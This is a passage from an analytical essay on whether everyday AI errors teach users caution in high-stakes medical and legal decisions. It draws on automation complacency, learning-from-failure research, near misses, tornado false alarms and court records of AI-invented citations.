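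In spring 2025, *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the same 71 computer science students before and after a lecture on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and again after a ten-day project with it. About half had never used it before. Trust rose on average. Students said that correct code from Copilot raised their trust and that wrong suggestions lowered it. After the project, they also stressed that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do some of the work by hand. They seem to have become both more trusting and more aware of the tool's limits.

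Shah and colleagues had no comparison group, and the lecture included demonstrations of what Copilot does well, so the students' own use doesn't account for the whole increase. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning engineers at a large software company either to start using Copilot for three weeks or to go without it. The engineers came to see AI coding tools as more useful and enjoyable, but their views on whether AI-generated code was trustworthy did not change.

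This is the only one of the three studies that can separate the effect of using AI from other changes over time. But only 106 of the 228 enrolled engineers completed the study as instructed, and 42 of those already used Copilot and were not part of the random comparison. The 35 new users who remained were too few to reveal a small change in trust. The result still matters because people may rely more on a tool as it becomes more useful to them, even if they don't trust it more.

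Other studies follow people who use chatbots for company. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked people's responses to a purpose-built companion chatbot over four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier studies, lasting three to twelve weeks, that measured effects such as loneliness, emotional dependence and willingness to confide. For *Generative Confidants* (2026), 24 frequent users of AI for emotional support kept diaries, gave interviews and shared their chat transcripts. These studies can show how people become attached to a chatbot, but they reveal little about how people learn from factual errors, because it is hard to judge comfort as right or wrong.

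None of these studies tested whether catching a small AI error changes how people make a high-stakes decision months later. Research on automation and learning suggests four mechanisms that might connect the two.

### Watching less closely

The first is complacency. People who supervise consistently reliable automation miss more of its failures than people whose automation varies in reliability, according to the review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people do several tasks at once while automation handles one of them. The effect depends on people having other tasks, because they shift their attention to the ones that seem to need it. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it.

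Something similar happens on real roads. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten people a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. They recorded when drivers took both hands off the wheel or handled a phone or other electronics. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a summary by IIHS, the American road-safety institute behind the trial, reports that these lapses were at first about as common with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show them as at the start.

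In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 29 more drivers in three groups. In two groups, lapses became more common in the second fortnight. In the third, they were common from the beginning, perhaps because those drivers spent more time on roads where the system works well, and its easy successes made them careless sooner.

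Neither trial varied how often the system failed, so the drivers may have relaxed simply because the car had become familiar. Still, their behaviour shows that people can start to monitor automation less closely within weeks, even when a failure could kill them. The equivalent for a chatbot user would be to read answers less carefully or stop checking them.

Some of this is sensible, because checking catches fewer errors for the same effort as errors become rarer. If a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the loss from a wrong answer has to be ten times as large before a check is worth the effort. The woman can reasonably stop checking film credits, but she should still check doses, where the loss is much larger and the error rate may not have fallen as far.

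Complacency can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong, and a user checks nine answers in ten and catches every error in them. She then accepts one wrong answer in every hundred. If the error rate falls to 1% and she stops checking, she does much less work but still accepts one wrong answer in every hundred.

### Better systems offer fewer lessons

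A more reliable chatbot also gives even a careful user fewer errors to learn from. If it is wrong 1% of the time, and each error is independent, the chance of seeing no error in 50 checked uses is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

So about 61% of people who check 50 answers will find no mistakes. The table shows how this chance changes with the error rate.

| Error rate | Average number of errors in 50 checked answers | Chance of seeing none |
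|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 95% |

By the 3/*n* rule, even a clean record of 50 is compatible with an error rate of about 6%.

Seeing fewer everyday errors can leave people too trusting if high-stakes answers improve more slowly than everyday ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of everyday questions and 10% of medical questions wrong. After checking 50 everyday answers, most users would have seen no mistakes, so their everyday use would not have warned them that one in ten of its medical answers is wrong.

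People also tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had people choose between pairs of gambles. Some read the odds and payoffs, while others pressed buttons to sample outcomes from each gamble as many times as they liked before choosing one to play.

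In one pair, people could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of those who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling.

People typically sampled about 15 outcomes, or seven or eight from each gamble. The chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Many people therefore dismissed the large loss because they had never seen it, or had seen it less often than its true odds would suggest. Recent draws also influenced them more than early ones, so even a loss they had seen could lose its effect.

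Accepting a good chatbot's answers unchecked is the same kind of gamble. It saves a little effort nearly every time and occasionally leads to a large loss. A woman who read that one dosage answer in ten was wrong would probably check the packet, but she might not if she had instead asked seven dosage questions and nothing had gone wrong. She would also have less information than the people in the experiment. They saw the result of every draw, whereas a wrong dose often has no effect that she could trace to the chatbot.

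Earlier experiments found that a run of confident errors could lower trust for a long time, which seems to conflict with this. Both can be true because errors are spread unevenly among users. If a chatbot has a 1% error rate, about 61% of people will see no errors in 50 checks, 31% will see one and 9% will see two or more. Most users will therefore think the chatbot is more accurate than it is, while a few will, by chance, see an error rate several times the true one.

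### People who quit can't find out they were wrong

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes what happens to the unlucky few who get bad results early. It calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. The main evidence is a set of simulations in which learners repeat choices that went well and avoid choices that went badly. The learners drift away from options with variable results, even when those options are at least as good on average, because after a bad start they stop collecting the evidence that would change their minds.

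Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and each user checks its first five answers and quits if at least two are wrong. About 8% of users will quit, having seen an error rate of 40% or more. Another 59% will see no errors and think the chatbot is better than it is. If they keep using it and checking its answers, they will see errors and correct their view, but the people who quit won't see any more answers that could correct theirs.

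This asymmetry exists only if the remaining users keep checking the chatbot's answers. If they grow complacent, their mistaken view can last as long as that of the people who quit. Among people who started with the same system, complacency could therefore leave some current users trusting it too much, while the hot stove effect leaves some former users trusting it too little.

A user can also stop using AI for one kind of task and keep using it for the rest, like the user in Gans's model who stops asking about medicine. If the woman does this after one bad answer, she avoids wrong doses but also misses a correct warning when her son has a fever.

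Quitting also makes trust in AI harder to study. More than half of the engineers who enrolled in the trial by Butler and colleagues were missing from the final analysis, and *Generative Confidants* studied only frequent users. If disappointed people are more likely to leave, studies of those who remain will underestimate how much distrust errors cause.

### Lessons that go out of date

For users who stay, the system they have learned about may also change. The autumn's model updates changed how often leading chatbots guessed, and METR's estimate that AI slowed experienced developers down was out of date within a year. Outdated lessons can lead people to trust a system too little or too much. Someone who learned that a chatbot is bad at arithmetic may still avoid it for sums it can now do, while someone who learned that it declines questions it can't answer reliably may trust a new version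 that guesses.

Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a user can gather about any one version. If she checks three answers a week and a new version arrives every three months, she will check about 39 answers per version. Even if all of them are right, they rule out only error rates above about 7%. Her record with the old version is still some evidence about the new one if the two are similar, just as answers about films can be some evidence of how reliable the AI is about medicine. But she usually has no way to judge how similar the versions are.

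Cars have the same problem, since manufacturers now update their software too. Dikmen found that most Tesla owners consulted more than one source when their car received an update. He suggests that the release notes may not tell them enough, and that they want to know how the new features behave in practice. These owners were enthusiasts, and an update to a car can be hard to miss. A parent who occasionally uses a free chatbot is less likely to read about a new model and may not notice the change.

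There is some evidence that trust shifts when new models are released. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from 2022 to 2025. Trust and distrust were nearly balanced, with trust slightly ahead, and the balance shifted around major model releases. Personal experience was the most common reason people gave for their attitudes. But the posts don't follow the same people over time, so the shifts may reflect different people joining the discussion around a release. Ryser and colleagues name the effects of repeated use and software updates as questions for future research.

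Lessons about an AI's tone should last longer than lessons about its specific mistakes. The next version may get film directors right, but it will probably still sound just as sure when it is wrong. The woman is more likely to notice the improvement than the unchanged tone. If she asks about the same film and it names the right director, she may conclude that the problem is fixed and stop worrying about the dose as well.

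## What do studies of small failures in other fields predict?

The long-term studies of AI users didn't follow anyone from a minor mistake to a high-stakes decision. But researchers in other fields have spent decades studying whether small failures teach people to avoid large ones. They have studied surgeons, rocket launches and people living in the path of tornadoes, among others.

*Learning Through Failure: The Strategy of Small Losses* (Sitkin, 1992) makes the classic case for learning from small failures. An organization that always succeeds has little reason to look for faults, and one that has just suffered a disaster may be too busy defending itself to look for them. A small loss draws attention to a problem while it is still easy to fix.

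Sitkin didn't think every small failure was useful. *Failing to Learn and Learning to Fail (Intelligently)* (Cannon and Edmondson, 2005) lists five conditions he set for an "intelligent" failure. The table applies them to the chatbot's wrong film credit.

| Sitkin's condition | Does the wrong film credit meet it? |
|---|---|
| It results from thoughtfully planned action | No, the woman wanted an answer and wasn't testing the chatbot |
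| The outcome was uncertain | Yes, although she may have assumed the answer would be right |
| It is modest in scale | Yes |
| People respond to it promptly | Partly, because she corrects the answer but has no reason to look into it |
| The subject is familiar enough to learn from | Yes for films, but usually not for medicine |

The lack of planning matters because it makes the error harder to learn from. Bank of America tested new ideas in real branches and aimed for 30% of them to fail, so when one failed, the bank knew which idea it had been testing. The woman wasn't testing an idea, so she can blame the chatbot, her own wording or the obscurity of the film, and she would learn something different from each explanation. Amy Edmondson's later criteria, in an article for Corporate Rebels, explicitly require a failure to be "driven by a hypothesis".

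Cannon and Edmondson argue that organizations investigate catastrophes thoroughly but pay too little attention to the everyday mistakes that could have warned them. One exception was Kim Adcock, a doctor at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente. Even expert radiologists misread 10% to 15% of mammograms, mostly without finding out. Adcock used years of records to show individual radiologists how they were doing, which nobody does for chatbot users.

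### Do people learn less from failure than from success?

Sitkin's argument assumes that failure gets people's attention. In *Not Learning From Failure*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) found the opposite in five studies with 1,674 participants. In one study, telemarketers guessed the answers to two-option questions, such as whether poor customer service costs American companies about $60 billion or $90 billion a year. Half got feedback on questions they had answered correctly, and the other half on questions they had answered wrongly. Because each question had only two options, either kind of feedback revealed the right answer.

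On a later test, the telemarketers scored 62% after success feedback and 48% after failure feedback, according to Chicago Booth, Fishbach's business school. In another version, people guessed the meanings of symbols in an invented script and scored 80% after success feedback and 59% after failure feedback. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure hurts people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. Many participants could not remember which wrong answer they had given.

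However, people who watched someone else answer learned as much from that person's failures as from their successes. This is encouraging for chatbot users, because the wrong film credit was the chatbot's failure, so the woman can notice it without embarrassment. It becomes partly hers if she repeats the wrong name to friends and one corrects her.

A study of heart surgeons found a similar pattern. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but improved significantly after other surgeons' failures, according to *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a research review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018). The reviewers suggest that surgeons blamed their own failures on bad luck and other surgeons' failures on what those surgeons did. A chatbot user with the same habit would readily blame the chatbot for a bad answer,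 but might not ask why she had accepted it.

### Replications and a dispute

Keith, Horvath and colleagues repeated the symbol task with 520 people in two experiments (*Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, 2021). In the first, everyone could earn between $0.50 and $2.00, but the researchers told some people that they would gain money for each right answer and others that they would lose money for each wrong one. In the second, some people also saw the correct answer after each guess. Random guessing on the final test would score 50%.

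| Condition | Score after failure feedback | Score after success feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 52% | 88% |
| Loss for wrong answers | 70% | 79% |
| Correct answer not shown | 62% | 86% |
| Correct answer shown | 75% | 85% |

The original result replicated under the original conditions. When people stood to lose money or saw the correct answer, the remaining gaps between learning from success and learning from failure were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the possible loss, because the main test in the second experiment didn't clearly show that seeing the correct answer narrowed the gap. People didn't learn more from failure than from success in either experiment.

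These results suggest that the low stakes that make everyday errors safe to learn from also weaken the motive to learn. Keith and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people learn more from errors with more severe consequences. A wrong film credit does the woman almost no harm, and she won't learn the right name unless she looks it up.

*Learning from failure* (Gok and Fyfe, 2024) also reproduced the original effect. But the effect disappeared when people were learning a rule and received a short explanation of it after the feedback. In some conditions, people who had failed then learned new material better than those who had succeeded.

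*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* questions whether the symbol task measures learning, because people who learn nothing from the feedback may stick with their first guess. Suppose someone guesses that symbol A means an animal and hears that this is wrong. The test then asks which symbol means an object. The right answer is A, but someone who still believes the first guess will choose B. After success feedback, sticking with the first guess produces the right answer.

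A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *k* be the share of answers that people learn, the same after success and failure, and let *c* be how often they stick with their first guess on the rest. The expected scores are

after success: *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*

after failure: *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *c*).

If *k* is 39% and *c* is 67%, people would score 80% and 59% even if they learned equally from both kinds of feedback. These are the same scores as in the original symbol experiment. The commentary also reports an experiment that produced the same gap without any feedback.

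In their reply, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach accept that consistency can explain poor learning from failure in some tasks, but not in their original one. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) describes two obstacles in the task: the wish to stay consistent and the wish to avoid an unpleasant truth. How much each contributes remains unsettled. Either would leave some people with a belief that the feedback had just contradicted.

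Fishbach's review finds failure more useful when the alternative is passive reading. People who try to answer a question and then see the correct answer learn more than people who see the question and answer together. By analogy, relying on a chatbot and finding out that it was wrong could teach a user more than the standard notice that chatbots make mistakes. But people underrate what they can learn from failures. In one game Fishbach describes, three boxes hold a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players can learn where either the small gain or the loss is.

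A player who knows where the loss is can pick from the other two boxes, which are worth 50 cents on average. One who knows where the small gain is can take the 20 cents or gamble on the other two boxes, which are worth 30 cents on average. Yet about a third of players preferred to know where the small gain was. Fishbach adds that people overestimate how much failure improves others. For example, they assume that students who fail an exam will raise their grades. Anyone who expects everyday errors to make chatbot users wiser could be making the same mistake.

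### Rockets that fail

Unlike one person taking a quiz, an organization can learn by assigning people to find out what went wrong. Madsen and Desai (2010) found in *Failing to Learn?* that organizations launching rockets into orbit improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

The size of the failure also mattered. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), organizations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. Dahlin and colleagues describe similar results in mining, where costlier accidents did more to reduce later ones, and in railways, where companies whose accidents got more press coverage invested more in safety.

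NASA's experience with the space shuttle fits poorly with the idea that small losses teach best. In October 2002, foam broke off Atlantis's fuel tank during launch and dented part of a booster. The mission succeeded and shuttle flights continued. Three months later, foam from Columbia's tank damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. *Making the Most of Failure*, published in strategy+business, recounts that within months investigators had gone through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. NASA could have learned much of what it needed to know from the Atlantis incident, with far less harm, but that incident didn't prompt the same kind of investigation.

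Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen nevertheless recommends learning from smaller, less costly mistakes. This is consistent with the finding about large failures, because the launch records show what organizations did, while Madsen is describing what they could do if they took small failures as seriously as large ones.

There is also a statistical reason for caution about such studies. Many of them use an equation, set out in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017), that predicts the chance of the next failure from the number of past successes and failures. If more past failures go with a lower chance of failing again, researchers infer that the organization learned from them.

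Chance alone can produce that pattern if the analysis compares each organization only with its own average. Suppose companies each launch two rockets, learn nothing and have an even chance of failing each time. Among companies with exactly one failure, the second launch always has the opposite result from the first, so they would seem to learn a great deal from failure. This problem could exaggerate how much organizations learn from failure, though it doesn't obviously explain why they would learn more from larger failures.

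### Mistakes that happen to do no harm

The foam strike on Atlantis was a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped avert a failure. They asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

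In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. A near miss makes a danger feel smaller even when the calculated risk hasn't fallen.

A wrong answer should lower the woman's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy whether or not it does harm. If she counts a harmless mistake as a success, she will raise her estimate slightly instead. She learns very little from the absence of harm if most wrong answers are harmless.

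Suppose the chatbot suggests twice the correct dose for her son, and she sees the right figure on the packet before giving him the medicine. She could conclude that she nearly gave him a double dose, or that there was no danger because she catches such mistakes. The second conclusion is reasonable only if she always reads the packet. If she happened to glance at it while looking for a spoon, she was lucky and might not be next time. Either way, she can't infer that the chatbot's mistakes are easy to spot, because she doesn't know about the ones she missed.

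Schneier's (2015) blog post *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* describes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin on how people's view of a near miss affects what they do next. People underestimated later dangers and took more risks when they saw near misses as disasters that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw them as disasters that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about hurricanes and oil drilling.

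Harmless mistakes are common in skilled work. Dahlin and colleagues cite studies in which airline crews made an error at least every four minutes and nurses made one every hour, nearly always without harm. People can gradually accept such errors as normal, which sociologists call the normalization of deviance. Seeing others make errors doesn't necessarily prevent this. Japanese nuclear companies learned nothing from other firms' harmless errors when they had made similar errors without harm themselves.

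People can also learn a lot from near misses. Banks learned more from other banks that nearly failed than from those that did fail, possibly because the survivors could explain how they had recovered. The danger to those banks was also obvious. A wrong film credit could never have hurt anyone, so it isn't a near miss, and the woman has to imagine the same mistake in a dose before she sees it as a warning.

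### False alarms and tornadoes

Tornado warnings are a real-life test of how minor errors affect people's behaviour when their lives are at risk. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States have been false alarms, so a family that always takes shelter would go to the basement about four times for every warning that came true. Each false alarm wastes a little of their time, but ignoring a true warning could kill them.

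*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analyzed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

If false alarms caused the extra deaths, then residents learned from minor errors to distrust the warnings, and that distrust harmed them when their lives were at risk. Their estimate of the warnings' accuracy may even have been right, but they required too much accuracy before going to the basement for a few minutes. The woman would make the same mistake if the chatbot's silly errors about films led her to ignore its warning about a dose, which is worth heeding even if it has only a small chance of being right.

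But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe whether people ignored the warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked residents of the southeastern United States what they did when a warning came. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action or how many false alarms they thought there were. Residents generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

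People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, and so were people who thought the warnings were more accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously. The "cry wolf" story and the story about everyday AI errors share a weakness, because people can't learn from an error rate they haven't noticed.

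The two studies are hard to reconcile. Frequent false alarms may lead people to tune out warnings even if they can't estimate how common false alarms are. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the casualty analysis missed, and people may misreport what they do during a storm. In The Christian Science Monitor's 2017 article *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons still saw merit in reducing false alarms. By then, forecasters were waiting for stronger evidence before issuing a warning, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less notice.

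Chatbot makers face a similar trade-off. A chatbot that adds "consult a doctor" to every answer about a headache will rarely miss a serious case, but users may learn to skip the sentence. A wrong answer and a needless warning can both be minor errors, but the wrong answer gives users a reason to check more, while the needless warning teaches them to ignore advice to check.

### From a recipe to a contract

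Even a correct lesson helps only if it comes to mind when someone needs it. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying what was learned in one situation to a new one. Transfer is near when the situations are similar, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of a familiar engine, and far when they look unrelated, as when a chess player applies a principle of the game to business.

After a century of research, psychologists still disagree about how often far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that this is because situations can differ in many ways, and researchers have compared studies that did not test the same ones. They identify nine dimensions, six of which concern the context in which people learn something and later use it. They think it is a mistake to look for a single overall measure of far transfer.

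Suppose a chatbot gives a woman a cake recipe that lists a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon, and she ruins the cake. Six months later, she asks the chatbot to explain a tenancy agreement, and it wrongly tells her she can leave with a month's notice.

| Context | The recipe | The contract |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Baking | Tenancy law |
| Place | Her kitchen | A letting agent's office |
| Time | Spring | Autumn |
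| Purpose | Making a cake for fun | Committing herself to a year's rent |
| Company | Alone | An agent waiting for her signature |
| Form | A cake that tastes of salt | Ten pages of legal text |

The contract differs from the recipe on every dimension, so Barnett and Ceci would class this as very far transfer. Most experiments on how trust carries over between tasks changed only the subject of the questions, which participants answered in the same place, for the same purpose and within minutes of each other. Those results probably overstate how readily someone in a letting agent's office would remember a ruined cake.

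Barnett and Ceci's other three dimensions concern what people learn, how their performance should change and how much they have to remember. A lesson about salt in cakes won't help the woman with a contract, but the broader lesson about the chatbot's confident tone does apply. Nothing in the contract will remind her of it, though. An experimenter who asks "How far do you trust this AI?" gives people a reminder they don't get in everyday life.

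Chatbots have one advantage over most examples of far transfer. The recipe and the contract appear in the same app, which could remind her of the earlier mistake. But it could just as easily remind her of the hundreds of times the chatbot was right. She might also carry a general distrust from baking to law without remembering the cake, but that distrust wouldn't help her decide what to check.

The Lookstein Center's *Teaching Transfer* describes the belief that students will apply what they learn in one setting to another on their own as the "Bo Peep" theory, after the nursery rhyme in which the lost sheep come home if left alone. Schools have often relied on this theory, although research suggests that it is far too optimistic. The hope that an AI's mistakes in recipes will teach people to be cautious when they use it for contracts depends on the same theory.

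### When small failures teach

Dahlin and colleagues group what helps people learn from failure under opportunity, motivation and ability. People have the most opportunity to learn when they find out about an error soon and can see what caused it. Car and train travel have become much safer over the past few decades, while hospitals have made little progress in reducing errors. They think this is partly because very sick patients can die after perfect treatment and others recover despite mistakes. Similarly, an AI's mistake about a film is easier to learn from than its mistake about a child's fever, because the child may recover despite bad advice.

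People are motivated to learn from an error only if it does some harm or they recognize how much harm a similar one could do. Everyday AI errors rarely do enough harm, so users have to connect them to more serious decisions themselves. It also helps if people can admit an error without being blamed, which should be easier when the chatbot made it.

Ability means being able to work out a lesson that applies beyond the original case. Israeli fighter crews compare their memories of every mission with footage from the aircraft's cameras, whether or not anything went wrong, which lets them find errors that had no consequences. Error management training, which lets trainees make mistakes and uses those mistakes as exercises, has also helped people deal with new problems. Harder cases may teach more than easy ones. British fertility clinics that had to accept hard-to-treat patients started with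 more failures than clinics that could turn them away, but improved faster with patients of every kind.

The lesson also has to last. After recalling a drug, pharmaceutical companies worked to prevent further recalls, but their attention gradually returned to profits. Dahlin and colleagues conclude that such gains can disappear unless people build them into equipment or routines. The woman's routine would be to read the packet every time she gives her son medicine, so that she doesn't have to remember the film.

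## Do regular users take more care with medical and legal questions?

Lawyers are supposed to look up every case before they cite it to a court, a routine much like reading the medicine packet. Chatbots sometimes invent cases, complete with quotations, and when someone files one and gets caught, the judge often describes it in a ruling. These rulings are among the few public records of people relying on AI when a mistake could harm them.

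Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected these rulings since April 2025. His collection had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). As Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It excludes fake citations that people invented without AI and, with a few exceptions, cases where AI use was only alleged.

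Most of the people in Charlotin's records are not lawyers. When Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the records on 12 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases came from the United States. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by the download date. Charlotin began collecting cases only in 2025, so the counts for earlier years may be less complete.

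Readers can easily mistake the headline total for a count of disgraced lawyers. In February 2026, an American appeals court cited Charlotin's figure of 239 cases involving lawyers in the United States, which eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) described as surprisingly low. Some entries record only a warning. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers were marked as having led to a professional sanction.

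### A count with no denominator

Suppose 1,000 lawyers each get an invented case from a chatbot. Years of small AI mistakes have taught 950 of them to check, so they look the case up and delete it. The other 50 file it. At most 50 of the cases will reach the database, and someone reading them would see no evidence that the other 950 lawyers had learned to check.

The number of cases on record is roughly

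*N* × *f* × *m* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *f* is the chance that the AI made something up in one of them, *m* is the chance that the filer missed it, and *c* is the chance that the court caught it and wrote about it. Only *m* depends on how careful the filer was. If four times as many filings used AI and filers became half as likely to miss a fabrication, the number of cases would still double. The rise in lawyers' cases since 2023 is therefore compatible with lawyers becoming more careful.

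A fall in the count is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace that would give about 200 by the end of December. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, which would lower *f*. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best model from mid-2024. OpenAI has since released newer models, so Charlotin could still be right about the past few months. Lawyers may also be checking more, or courts may be missing subtler errors.

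Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That may well be true, but nobody knows how many filings used AI, so we can't calculate a rate. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 cases in October (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His list includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

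### What filers say about using AI before

Individual cases can show how someone came to trust an invented citation, but not how often this happens. The first to become famous was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, which a New York judge ruled on in June 2023. According to Charlotin's summary, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their limited research subscription made it hard to find federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist.

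When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers defended them and filed what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. They had relied on ChatGPT to check its own citations. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm for failing to check the cases and for defending them after doubts arose.

Later that year Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had to explain to a court how invented cases had got into a motion to end his supervised release early. He had found them with Bard, then Google's chatbot, and passed them to the lawyer handling the motion. In a declaration quoted by the AI Incident Database, Cohen described Bard as "a super-charged search engine" and said he "had repeatedly used it in other contexts to (successfully) find accurate information online".

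Cohen's experience was nearly the reverse of learning from the film mistake. He said he had seen Bard do well on ordinary questions and expected it to do well on legal ones. His new lawyer told the judge that Cohen had not realized how unreliable Bard was for legal research, according to ABA Journal's *Fake citations in legal brief were generated by Google Bard AI program*. Cohen also thought the lawyer handling the motion would confirm that the cases existed, so he may have been relying on that lawyer as much as on Bard.

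Filers have a reason not to tell a judge that they had often caught a chatbot making things up, because admitting it would make them look reckless rather than merely naive. Court records will therefore tend to contain stories like Cohen's, even if many filers had noticed errors before and ignored them.

### Caught twice

Repeat offenders are more informative because they certainly knew about an earlier error. Their next filing was also the same kind of task, so they hardly had to generalize from that error.

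In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, the opposing side told the court that a lawyer's brief contained 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. The lawyer kept using the same research methods and still didn't check the results, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer's written explanation to the judge also seemed to be AI-written and contained a false citation, the National Law Review reports. A few days before the hearing about these errors, the lawyer submitted another brief containing more errors of the same kind.

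In April 2026, a federal judge ordered a New Jersey lawyer to pay $5,000 for a second set of made-up citations. The lawyer could not give "any valid reason" for not checking them, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026).

Other repeat cases are less clear. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado court penalized lawyers in 2025 for a filing with nearly thirty defective citations, and again in 2026 for a brief that attributed a real decision to the wrong court. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, the judge doubted that the second error was purely human but did not establish that AI had caused it. *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that a Connecticut lawyer received a second sanction over two similar filings from the same June. The lawyer may have submitted both before the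 first sanction, in which case the second sanction doesn't show that the lawyer ignored the first. The lawyer has promised never to use generative AI at work again.

Training and office policies don't always work either. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer filed quotations that didn't exist, then corrected the filing only by deleting the quotation marks, leaving the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused of Filing Brief Riddled with AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports a new, so far unproven accusation against a large firm that had told a judge it had adopted a citation-checking policy.

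These cases show that some people repeat an error even after a public and expensive lesson. An everyday AI error, such as a wrong film credit, probably wouldn't have taught them more. But the cases don't show how many lawyers are like this, because a lawyer who paid a fine and then checked every citation from then on would appear in the database only once. To estimate how often lawyers repeat the error, a researcher could follow everyone sanctioned in 2025 and count how many appeared in the database again within a year. That count would still miss lawyers who cited another invented case without getting caught.

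Lawyers could also have learned from other people's mistakes. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that the publicity around the first case would "inoculate" lawyers against repeating the mistake, a hope he now calls naive. Some lawyers clearly did repeat it, but the database can't show how many avoided it because of the publicity.

### Who asks a chatbot about their health?

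Surveys about using chatbots for health questions include people who are careful, but they rarely record whether a chatbot's answer was right or what happened to the person who followed it.

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information and 20% used them for medical advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Many of the people who searched with chatbots but didn't use them for medical advice may not have had a medical question, so these figures don't show that they thought it too risky to ask one.

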